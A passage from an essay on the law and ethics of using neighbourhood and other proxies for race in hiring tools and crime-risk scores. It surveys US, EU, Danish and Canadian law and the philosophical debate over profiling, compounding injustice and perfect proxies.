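The Office's position also creates a problem for companies considering less discriminatory algorithms. The Office treats refusing an equally good alternative as a sign of discrimination, but it also treats a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A company might therefore be at risk if it kept its old model, and also if it switched because the new one rejected fewer Black applicants. It would be safer to compare models before using any of them and to choose on accuracy as well as racial effect, but the opinion does not guarantee that this would be enough.

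Other agencies have followed. The Education Department repealed its disparate impact rules in July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. On 28 October the EEOC voted 2–1 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The withdrawal took effect at once, though the EEOC said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance.

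The commission has also moved to repeal what appears to be the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that a proposed repeal had gone to the White House for review. The commission had apparently not completed the repeal by early December. Judges could still use the four-fifths rule after a repeal, since they have always treated it as a rule of thumb.

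### Statutes, private suits and state law

The three steps remain in Title VII, and only Congress can remove them. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private and state-law claims remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and *Inclusive Communities* still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Former leaders of the EEOC have warned that the opinion could put employers at risk, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who relies on the opinion and stops checking a hiring tool can still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

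Private suits, however, are a weaker safeguard than the statute suggests. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before suing, while a rejected applicant may not know that a model was used, let alone how it treated other applicants. The applicant also has to pay for an expert, and the claimant in *El* lost at summary judgment after offering no expert evidence to rebut the employer's.

Some states offer protection that does not depend on proving a racial disparity. New York generally forbids employers to reject someone over a past conviction unless it is directly related to the job or hiring the person would pose an unreasonable risk. Employers must consider factors much like those in *Green*, including the time that has passed. Applicants of any race can use this law without having to establish why conviction rates differ.

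Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Courts applying the zip code provision will have to define a proxy. Defining it by correlation with race would outlaw almost any use of zip codes in a segregated city, while requiring intent to discriminate would add little to the existing ban on intentional discrimination.

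## European and Canadian law on neighbourhood and profile

Judges in the European Union, like those in Illinois, have to decide when a neutral criterion stands in for race, but the EU law they apply does not use the word "proxy". The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids racial discrimination in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage without objective justification.

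The justification has to pass a proportionality test. The aim must be legitimate, and the means must be appropriate, meaning that they help to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work as well. Even a necessary measure fails if its harm is out of proportion to the aim. The American necessity defence has no clear counterpart to this last step. Only indirect discrimination can be justified this way. Direct racial discrimination is unlawful apart from a few narrow exceptions, so whether a neighbourhood rule is lawful can depend on whether it discriminates directly or indirectly.

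### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

The leading case on neighbourhood is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ fixed all the meters in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, to pylons six or seven metres above the ground, but put them at 1.7 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, believed CHEZ was overcharging her but could not read her meter to check. CHEZ said it had raised the meters because people there tampered with them and made illegal, dangerous connections. A court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice how to apply the directive.

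Nikolova is not Roma. The judges held that the directive protected her anyway, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours and their ethnic origin was the alleged reason for it.

The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even if it had other reasons too. The Court of Justice left that finding to the Sofia court but listed evidence that could support it. CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. Bulgaria's equality commission said CHEZ had asserted in other cases that Roma did most of the tampering. CHEZ raised every household's meter in those districts, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. When the Sofia court asked for proof of tampering, CHEZ replied that the problem was common knowledge.

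If such facts suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with who lived in the district. This is nearly the reverse of the presumption of good faith in *Allen v. Milligan*. A real difference in tampering could help CHEZ, but only if the company had applied the same standard everywhere. If a tenth of households tampered in both a Roma district and a mainly ethnic Bulgarian one, and CHEZ raised the meters only in the Roma district, tampering could not explain the choice.

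If the Sofia court found no ethnic reason, choosing districts by their recorded tampering would be a neutral criterion that mostly burdened Roma, and CHEZ would have to justify it. The judges accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably helped. But they required CHEZ to establish that the tampering had actually happened, how much of it there had been, and why a major risk remained some 25 years later. (That is the court's own count, although the Dupnitsa meters had been up for only about 15 years.)

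CHEZ therefore had to prove that offences had occurred. A list of recorded incidents might not be enough, since it could reflect where inspectors went most often. The judgment does not discuss how to correct for this, but it puts the burden of proof on the company that relies on the claim.

Even good proof might not have justified the practice. Other electricity companies had moved their meters back to a normal height and found different ways to stop tampering, which suggested that high meters were unnecessary. The Sofia court also had to weigh the insult to residents, their difficulty in checking their bills, and the fact that most of them had apparently done nothing wrong. The Court of Justice thought the harm looked disproportionate but left the final assessment to the Sofia court.

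### Proxies without a defence

*CHEZ* made direct discrimination depend on the company's reasons, which a learned model does not have. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model can still discriminate directly if it uses a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, which they call inherent direct discrimination. For example, the Court of Justice has long treated refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, whatever the employer thinks of women. Similarly, where the law bars same-sex couples from marrying, a credit score that rates married applicants higher would discriminate directly by sexual orientation.

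Their test uses the distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use. For capacity, they think the cases require a deterministic link, meaning that the criterion would not apply to the person but for the protected trait. A correlation supports only a claim of indirect discrimination. For use, the criterion must significantly influence the person's worse result, though it need not be the main cause.

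British judges apply a stricter version of the first step, requiring everyone the criterion disadvantages to have the protected trait. In a 1990 case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men had to pay between those ages, so the rule was direct discrimination. The Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. It said in 2021 that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical symbols could be direct discrimination, although the ban would also affect someone wearing a big political badge.

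Postcode would usually fail this test. If a fifth of East's residents belong to another racial group, a tool that marks down East marks them down too, and few residents could show that they would live elsewhere but for their race. But Weerts and colleagues point out that variables can form an inextricable link together even when none does so alone. Suppose a school admitted only boys until 2000. Knowing that someone attended it reveals little about their sex today, but everyone who attended it and is over 50 is a man. A model that combines address, birthplace and school could identify ethnicity in a similar way, and its designer might never notice.

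If such a link were found, the tool's user could no longer defend it by pointing to real differences in base rates. Weerts and colleagues cite the *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, in which the Court of Justice rejected insurance premiums based on sex even though sex helps to predict claims. Better crime data would therefore make no difference for a proxy inextricably linked to ethnicity, but would still matter for an ordinary postcode, because the user could try to justify the tool as proportionate. A claim could also fail at the second step. OxRec's neighbourhood score, for example, may have too small an effect to count as a significant influence, unless it matters much more for a particular person than on average.

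Weerts and colleagues present their test as a way to find the clearest cases, and warn that passing it does not prove a model is lawful. The requirement of a deterministic link is their own interpretation of judgments that do not state it.

### Denmark's housing law

A Danish law of 2018 uses crime and ethnic background together to classify neighbourhoods. A public housing area counts as vulnerable if it meets at least two of four social criteria. One criterion is that the share of residents with convictions under the criminal, weapons or drugs laws is at least three times the national average, according to *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* by Rosenberg Khawaja, a lawyer for tenants who challenged the law.

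The harshest consequences apply if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half the residents for five years. The area then becomes a "transformation area", formerly a "hard ghetto", and its landlord must plan to reduce the share of public family housing by 2030, which can mean ending people's leases. Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse, met all four social criteria, and 55.6% of its residents were in the "non-Western" category, according to the order in which Østre Landsret (2023), Denmark's Eastern High Court, referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

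López Zurita (2026) explains in *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* that an area with the same social problems but a smaller "non-Western" share does not need such a plan. If two estates have identical conviction and unemployment rates, but the "non-Western" share has stayed at 49% in one and 51% in the other, only residents of the second face the plan. Crime cannot explain the difference, because the conviction rates are the same. This makes the law unusually easy to analyse, since the comparison doesn't require an estimate of unrecorded crime.

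The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a summary of its judgment in case C-417/23, draws on the same comparison. Residents of transformation areas appeared to face a greater risk of losing their homes than people in similar areas below the threshold. This would be direct discrimination if the "non-Western" criterion was really based on ethnic origin. The judges said that country of birth or nationality alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin. But a criterion that covers many ethnic groups can be inseparable from ethnicity, and the documents behind the law may help show this. If the Danish courts found no direct discrimination, they would have to consider indirect discrimination, including whether a law that exempts otherwise similar areas pursues social cohesion consistently.

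De Vries and Ganty, writing for EU Law Analysis (2026), call the judges' treatment of ethnic origin "a step forward but not quite there yet". The judgment left national courts considerable discretion, which Denmark's Supreme Court used on 23 November 2026 in a case about Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør. A housing association had ended 91 leases there to keep the area from being classed as a hard ghetto. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, the Supreme Court held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, so even a deliberate attempt to bring the "non-Western" share down to 50% would not be direct discrimination.

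The court's notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), adds that the criterion is not indirect discrimination either. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the court found nothing in the case to establish that the evictions were indirect discrimination. The tenants' lawyer complained that the judges had read the law but had not listened to his argument about the reality.

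The Supreme Court's view has some support, since "non-Western" covers people from most of the world and the Court of Justice had said that birthplace alone does not determine ethnicity. It is harder to explain why areas with equal crime and unemployment should be treated differently. The government could reply that a concentration of immigrants itself makes integration harder. That may be a legitimate concern, but it is different from arguing that the area has more crime. The Supreme Court's case did not involve the two estates in C-417/23, Ringparken and Copenhagen's Mjølnerparken.

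### Police stops and human rights

The Racial Equality Directive does not list policing among the fields it covers. People who object to police profiling have relied instead on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies to 46 countries. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), officers had turned a Chechen man back at a checkpoint. The court held that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. So an officer who stops someone mainly because of ethnicity cannot defend the stop even with accurate crime figures.

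It is hard to prove that police stopped someone because of race. In *Muhammad v. Spain* (2022), a Pakistani man complained about an identity check in Barcelona, pointing out that officers had not stopped anyone from the white majority on the same street. The European Court of Human Rights did not think this established a racial motive, and accepted that his behaviour had prompted the check. On the same day, in *Basu v. Germany*, it ruled against Germany because no independent body had properly investigated a similar complaint about a check on a train. It did not decide whether the check itself was discriminatory.

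Mohamed Wa Baile, a Black Swiss man, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024. Police had stopped him at Zurich's main station because, an officer said, he had looked away from them. The court found that the Swiss courts had not examined his complaint properly and that Switzerland had not rebutted the presumption of discrimination. In *Seydi and Others v. France* (2025), only one of six men won. Officers had checked him three times in ten days, and the government gave no objective justification. The other five lost because general evidence that French police check minorities more often was not enough without stronger evidence about their own stops.

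These judgments concern individual encounters, so the courts, unlike Judge Scheindlin in *Floyd*, did not have to choose between benchmarks. The judgments are therefore a better guide to what an officer may consider than to how many stops a police force should make in East. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court went further in limiting what officers may consider, and barred border police from using race even as one of several factors in choosing whom to check.

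### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists place of residence, nationality and level of debt as examples of such characteristics, and bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. The ban would therefore apply to a score based only on such facts, even if it predicted crime accurately for every ethnic group.

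An exception covers systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if a witness has identified a suspect, police could use software to help them evaluate the case. It is less clear whether a past arrest is enough. The arrest is easy to verify, but it concerns an earlier event and might only reflect heavy patrols on the person's street.

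Tools such as OxRec probably fall outside the ban because they also use past convictions and officers make the final assessment. A designer could therefore avoid the ban by adding criminal history to an address, even if the address still affects the score. The Act classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling as high-risk, so their makers and users must meet safety and documentation duties once those rules apply.

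The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that forecasting where crime will happen is generally outside the ban, because it does not assess a particular person. A system that also scores individuals could fall within it. One of the guidelines' examples of a prohibited system predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban therefore stops police from using software to rate a man as dangerous solely because he lives in East, but not from using it to send more officers to his street. An arrest by those officers could then make a later score about him lawful.

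Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban. Each country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, which matters because police forces are the most likely users of the banned systems. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(d) by early December 2026.

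### Canada's duty to check

The Supreme Court of Canada has also limited what police may infer from a neighbourhood. In *R. v. Le* (2019), officers entered the backyard of a Toronto housing co-operative without a warrant and questioned four young Black men and one young Asian man. The majority held that the officers had detained the men unlawfully, and that a neighbourhood's reputation for crime does not entitle police to intrude on its residents more readily.

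In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' designers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. An expert testified that the tools might work less well for Indigenous prisoners, and the prison service had known of such concerns since 2000 but had not resolved them.

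Ewert lost his claim of unconstitutional discrimination because he did not prove that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. But a statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The court held, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them. The service had to find out whether they worked for Indigenous people, and might have to stop using them if they did not. The dissenting judges thought the statute concerned accurate record-keeping, not the validity of psychological tests.

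This route does not require a prisoner to prove that a tool is biased. Prisoners rarely have the data to do so, and many discrimination claims fail for that reason. Nor does anyone have to decide whether a variable is a proxy. But the route depends on a specific statute about prisons, and a tool could pass the check and still give Indigenous prisoners higher scores on average.

The check also depends on how accurately reconviction measures reoffending. Suppose 40% of Indigenous prisoners and 40% of other prisoners with the same score reoffend after release, but police detect three-quarters of the Indigenous reoffenders and half of the others. The reconviction rates would be 30% and 20%, so a researcher would conclude that the tool underestimates Indigenous prisoners' risk, and the prison service might raise their scores in an attempt to make them more accurate.

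## Whether an accurate correlation can still be wrong to use

Suppose a perfect survey confirms case 2 in the two-district town. Each year 20% of East's residents commit a crime, compared with 10% of West's, and arrests follow the same pattern. A tool that counts an East address against someone would then reflect a real difference in offending.

Philosophers have mostly debated a more blatant practice, in which police treat race itself as a sign of crime, and they too try to set aside the problem of bad data. Mogensen, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, uses Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's idea of "unalloyed" profiling, in which the statistics are accurate, the officers have no prejudice, the laws and tactics are otherwise acceptable, and profiling reduces crime, though the society may still be racist. In a 2004 Gallup poll, 67% of Americans rejected any use of race to predict crime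 in traffic stops. Mogensen thinks much of this opposition would remain even if profiling were unalloyed.

### Security and the interests of victims

The best-known defence of profiling is Risse and Zeckhauser's *Racial Profiling*. They assume that some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that police prevent more crime for the same money and disruption if they take this into account. If either assumption fails, they see no case for profiling. They also condemn police abuse and any searches of minorities beyond what helps reduce crime.

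The law professor Randall Kennedy argued that profiling causes too much resentment, hurt and loss of trust in the police. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm is "expressive", meaning that it stems mainly from harm done by other practices. They conjecture that in an America without racism, nobody would much mind police using race, just as few young men mind that police watch them more closely than elderly women. They think Black Americans would be only slightly better off if America abolished profiling and changed nothing else. If so, the harm that profiling adds is small enough for a reduction in crime to outweigh it.

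A harm can depend on a background of injustice and still be avoidable. Risse and Zeckhauser give the example of a neo-Nazi march through a neighbourhood where Holocaust survivors live. The march hurts because of history, yet cancelling it would prevent all of that hurt. A utilitarian cares about how much harm would disappear if profiling stopped, and here Risse and Zeckhauser admit that their argument "leaves an empirical gap". Annabelle Lever, whom Mogensen quotes, argues that profiling makes racism worse by publicly linking Black people with crime.

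Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, imagines a society where platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that doctors would not be justified in profiling them even if this reduced the disease. Real doctors use ancestry and age to decide whom to screen, so the example is not decisive.

Profiling may distribute burdens unfairly even if it does more good than harm. People often bear unequal burdens for a public good, Risse and Zeckhauser point out, as when residents near an airport endure noise from a new runway. If a group objects to such a burden, Risse and Zeckhauser think it is enough that the group benefits on balance. Most crimes by Black Americans have Black victims, and young men commit a disproportionate share of them against older people. Risse and Zeckhauser compare profiling to a contract between generations,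 in which innocent young men put up with more stops and are safer for the rest of their lives.

They add an argument about peer pressure. Suppose a teenager's friend has joined a gang, and the teenager assigns a value of 8 to joining too and 4 to staying out, so he joins. If effective policing cuts the value of joining to 2, he stays out. Both boys would have preferred this, because each assigns a value of 10 to neither of them joining.

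Risse and Zeckhauser see limits to this argument. They want the affected communities to endorse the bargain democratically, because many Black Americans reject it and have good reason to distrust the police who would carry it out. Even if the group benefits, some members may end up worse off. State troopers in New Jersey stopped Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist, more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000 and, by his account, never gave him a ticket. He probably gained nothing from these stops. Risse and Zeckhauser would ask someone like him to bear such a burden only if the need to fight crime were urgent. They also suggest compensating everyone whom police search but do not arrest.

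In one of their examples, 10% of people of every race are criminals in one neighbourhood, and 50% are in another. Group X has 100 members, 80 living in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. Group Y also has 100 members, 20 living in the first and 80 in the second. Overall, 18% of X and 42% of Y are criminals, but someone who already knows where a person lives learns nothing more from the person's race. If people rarely move between the two neighbourhoods, there is still a case for using neighbourhood but no longer one for using race.

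The victims' argument is therefore strongest when it supports a neutral variable. It shows that people in East have a strong interest in reducing crime, which critics of risk scores sometimes neglect, but not that detaining more of their neighbours is the best way to do that.

### Treating people as individuals

Kennedy also holds that public authorities should judge individuals "on the basis of their own conduct". The usual reply is that every prediction generalises. A judge who sees three past convictions and expects a fourth is relying on how other people with three convictions have behaved.

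The objection can't simply be that nobody chooses their race. Mogensen observes that most of us accept higher car insurance premiums for young men and a minimum voting age, though nobody chooses their age either. Few people complained in 2002 when police profiled the unknown sniper in the Washington area as white. (The two perpetrators were Black.)

So the demand for individual treatment needs a more precise meaning. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, favour the philosopher Laurence Thomas's reading, that the fault lies in using an unjustifiably coarse predictor when finer information is available. More data can answer this complaint, since a tool that uses hundreds of facts about a person would treat him more individually than a twelve-item questionnaire, even if one of those facts were his address. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch also thinks that computers may protect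 fairness better than people do, because they don't rely on human stereotypes. But he holds that a statistically correct profile can still be unfair, and he proposes an index to measure how fair a profile is.

Benjamin Eidelson's book *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that treating people as individuals requires respecting their autonomy by giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. On this view, a court could use an East address as long as it also took proper account of what the defendant had done.

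In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Renée Jorgensen argues that the right to individual treatment protects a fair distribution of the burdens of law enforcement. People must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts through their own choices. On this view, a conviction can be a fair predictor, but an address in East is an unfair one for somebody who can't afford to move. Jorgensen objects only to generalising from certain facts, which answers the point that all prediction generalises.

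It also seems to rule out age, one of the best predictors of crime. A defender could say that the effects of using age even out over a lifetime, since everyone who reaches fifty was once twenty. Risse and Zeckhauser say this about insurance premiums for the young. The effects of using where people live don't even out in the same way, because most people in West will never live in East.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

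The objection might instead concern why East has more crime. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, separates injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as excessive policing, from injustice whose effects the data record accurately. If underfunded schools leave children with fewer skills, a fair test will show that. Hellman expects the first problem to shrink as data collection improves and the second to remain.

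Hellman argues that we have a moral reason not to compound an injustice. Someone does this by taking the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim's situation worse. In her main example, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and so more likely to die that year. The insurer's figures are correct, but its decision means the abuse now costs Amy money too. In a less direct case, an employer rejects Aliyah for lacking skills that her unjustly funded school never taught her. The employer cares only about the skills, but Hellman thinks it still compounds the injustice.

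By the same reasoning, if segregation and deprivation raised the crime rate in East, a court that detains people partly for living there adds to what they have already suffered. Hellman thinks that good evidence of this cause, even without proof, gives the court a reason to avoid doing so, though the reason is weaker when the evidence is less certain. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes a similar rule for American courts, which would ask why sex predicts an outcome and presume against using it if past injustice is the likely explanation.

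Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman thinks a woman may leave an abusive partner even though his own childhood abuse helped make him violent. In hiring, she accepts that the principle may help only candidates who fall just short of their competitors. A real risk of serious violence could therefore outweigh the principle in a bail hearing.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He argues that Hellman's examples are persuasive because of two other concerns. The first is that we should avoid making badly off people worse off when they don't deserve it, which applies to Amy whether her misfortune came from a crime or an illness. The second is that an insurer who uses abuse to set prices seems to accept the abuse as normal.

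To test this, Eidelson imagines a prison that uses a personality test to decide whom to release early. One prisoner scores badly because being abused as a child made him more prone to violence. But the trait would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, and the prison has no interest in how he acquired it. Eidelson thinks the prison owes him the same as it owes other prisoners who are as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ here.

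Eidelson's argument is persuasive for the personality test, but it doesn't justify using every neutral variable. He expects criminal history to predict reoffending even in a just society, whereas an East address might predict crime only because segregation concentrated poverty there. If so, a court that counts the address relies on a pattern that would not exist without that injustice, which is close to the insurer's use of Amy's abuse. So even if Hellman's general principle fails, using postcode may be harder to defend than using a past conviction.

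### The pattern a decision leaves behind

Eidelson's own objection concerns the future effects of accurate selection. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible line such as race. Employers who know that a racial group has fewer skills on average will use race as a clue, and members of the group who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills. Segregation spreads the losses among neighbours and relatives, and stigma reduces other people's sympathy. Accurate selection sustains this inequality, even when the person selecting knows exactly how each applicant would perform and always chooses the best.

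This objection applies however the inequality arose, but only if a different decision would reduce it. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules to help Black applicants, many of whom then default and end up worse off. If this increased racial inequality overall, his argument would support the original rules. Detention raises the same problem. Jailing more people from East takes wages and parents out of the district, but releasing people who go on to rob their neighbours also harms it. We can't tell from the score's accuracy which does more damage.

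Mogensen thinks it is always somewhat unfair to judge people statistically by traits they didn't choose, but that this is usually a minor wrong which good reasons can outweigh. The wrong becomes serious when it is one of many similar acts that together oppress a group. He draws on the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would stop the bird from escaping. This explains why it seems tolerable to profile young men for car insurance but not to profile Black motorists.

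Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, denies that a worse result for one group is unjust in itself. He argues that justice concerns how individuals fare, not group averages, and that a disadvantage in one area isn't unjust if the overall distribution is fair. Eidelson can accept most of this, because he argues that racial patterns harm individuals. The overall distribution would also be hard to call fair in a town where injustice had made East poorer and more dangerous.

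The same disagreement about history affects Johnson's 2025 account of proxies. If Eidelson is right, a variable's origins in discrimination don't settle whether it is wrong to use.

### Base rates that a society helped to produce

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Racial Profiling Versus Community* (2006) examines who is entitled to defend profiling by citing crime rates. It builds on an argument by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen about a kidnapper. The kidnapper reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend could make this argument in good faith, but the kidnapper can't, because he is making the second premise true.

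Profiling is similar if a majority helped create the conditions that raise a minority's crime rate, and could change them but chooses not to. When members of the majority tell the minority that the statistics leave no alternative, they are citing a fact they are partly responsible for. In the town, West's voters might refuse to pay for better schools in East and then cite East's crime rate as a reason to detain more of its residents.

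This is a serious criticism of West's voters, but it doesn't show that the policy is wrong. The parents should probably still pay the ransom. A woman in East who has been robbed twice can cite the crime rate without embarrassment, since she did nothing to cause it. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that discrimination may be partly responsible for higher offending, and conclude that society should remove the causes rather than ignore the statistics. That reply works only if society is trying to remove the causes. If it isn't, the people bearing the burden can object that a measure meant to be temporary has become permanent.

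### Beliefs that the evidence supports

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone even before anyone acts on it. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington, and a white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Even if nearly all the Black men in the building worked there, making it statistically reasonable to assume that he did too, she still seems to have wronged him.

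The philosopher Tamar Gendler reached what she called the sad conclusion that where crime rates differ by race, it seems "impossible to be both rational and equitable" (quoted in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*). In her view, a person must either ignore the base rates or treat people differently because of them.

Defenders of a view called moral encroachment deny that we face this choice. They hold that the moral risks of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. Rima Basu argues that beliefs can themselves wrong people, so a belief that would demean someone if false needs better support than an ordinary one. Renée Jorgensen, writing as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, distinguishes thinking something probable from accepting it, which means treating it as settled. If everyone accepts the same racial generalisation, the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Sarah Moss argues that we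 often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception. Someone who does this can't rule out the exception with statistics alone, so they don't know that the generalisation holds for that person.

Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that we don't need moral standards of evidence to explain these cases. Many racist beliefs go beyond the evidence. The woman at the club, for instance, might have noticed that Franklin was not in uniform. When the evidence does support a belief, Gardiner looks for the fault elsewhere, such as in what the person chose to notice or dwell on. It is also unclear how a belief's potential harm could affect whether the evidence makes it likely to be true. Gardiner's account of evidence seems better, though Bolinger's distinction between probability and acceptance is useful either way.

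A risk score gives only a probability, so a judge who reads that a defendant has a 20% chance of offending and concludes that he is dangerous believes something the score doesn't support. But a judge could avoid this mistake by keeping the 20% in mind, and still detain him. Alexandra Lloyd tries to extend the objection to such cases. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Suspecting, Blaming, and Profiling*, Lloyd argues that profiling typically involves suspicion, that suspicion involves blame, and that blame requires a full and justified belief that the person did something wrong. It is doubtful that suspicion involves blame, since airport staff can search a bag without blaming its owner for anything.

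Moral limits on belief therefore apply mainly to how officials interpret a score. A man jailed because of a 20% risk has a complaint about his detention even if everyone involved held the right beliefs about him.

### A neutral variable that encodes race exactly

Most of these arguments concern the open use of race. Davies and Douglas ask how much changes when a tool is not given race but learns a perfect proxy for it, meaning a combination of facts that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Adding race to such a tool would not change any of its classifications. In the two-district town, address is a perfect proxy when one racial group lives in West and the other in East.

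Whether using a perfect proxy counts as direct discrimination depends on what "on the basis of race" means. It doesn't count if the concept of race has to play a part in the decision, but it may if it is enough that a person's race causes the facts held against them. Davies and Douglas set this question aside and ask whether using a perfect proxy is as wrong as using race openly. They find that this depends on why discrimination is wrong.

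| Why discrimination is wrong | How a perfect proxy compares with open use of race |
|---|---|
| It penalises people for things they can't control | No clear difference |
| It doesn't treat people as individuals | No clear difference |
| It distributes harms and benefits badly | Equally bad, because every classification is the same |
| It humiliates people or damages trust | Possibly less bad, if people don't know about the proxy |
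| It comes from hatred or indifference | Depends on the decision-maker |
| It has a demeaning social meaning | Plausibly as bad, once people know what the proxy does |

Davies and Douglas illustrate the last row with two imaginary towns. Everyone in Springfield hates everyone in Shelbyville, but nobody in either town knows that all of Springfield is white and all of Shelbyville is Black. Then a visitor discovers the towns' racial makeup and learns that racism drove Shelbyville's founders out of Springfield. From then on, "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" plausibly expresses contempt for Black people, even if the speaker doesn't know what the visitor found. If Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black, the remark would be much less clearly racist. They think the same is true of a tool, so a weak proxy may express less disrespect than a perfect one, or none.

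Awkwardly, the fourth row seems to reward secrecy. Davies and Douglas answer that a secret practice avoids public scrutiny, which may make it worse overall.

An imperfect proxy can have harsher effects than a perfect one. Suppose poverty raises a group's rate of reoffending by 10 percentage points and close family ties lower it by 6. A tool that measures only poverty will overstate the group's risk by 6 points. A perfect proxy captures both influences and puts the difference at 4 points. Judged by how many members of the group receive harsh sentences, the perfect proxy is better.

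Removing race from the data can therefore achieve little morally if the remaining variables reproduce it. Davies and Douglas also conclude that corrections that use race openly, such as a different threshold for each group, can't be decisively rejected just because they may be direct discrimination. The uncorrected tool may be morally wrong in similar ways and to a similar degree.

### Detention, patrols and support

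A court could use a score to detain someone, a police force to plan patrols, and a city to offer someone a job. If 1,000 residents of East each have a 20% risk of committing a crime in the coming year, about 200 of them will commit one. If a court detains all 1,000, it locks up about 800 people who would have committed no crime. If a city offers them all work or addiction treatment, those 800 get something they may well want.

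Patrols fall somewhere in between. Extra officers in East protect the 80% of residents who commit no crime, and an officer walking down the street is little burden to them. The burden grows when officers start stopping people, as Randolph's experience shows, and it falls on the people stopped while the whole district shares the benefit.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's calculation for detention shows how much the response matters. If detaining someone does a quarter as much harm as a crime, detention is worthwhile only above a risk of 25%. The average resident's risk is 10% in one district and 20% in the other, so an address alone never justifies detention. If a support programme costs a fiftieth as much as a crime and prevents a quarter of the crimes its participants would otherwise commit, it is worthwhile above a risk of 8%, and average residents of both districts qualify. The difference between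 the districts would decide who qualifies only if a measure's threshold lay between 10% and 20%.

Mayson wants support to be the default response to risk wherever the data fairly represent serious crime. She argues that this would reduce the racial harm of prediction in the short term, because a high score would more often lead to help. In the long term, it could change the conditions that produce the risk. She therefore sees a use for algorithms that many critics would abolish.

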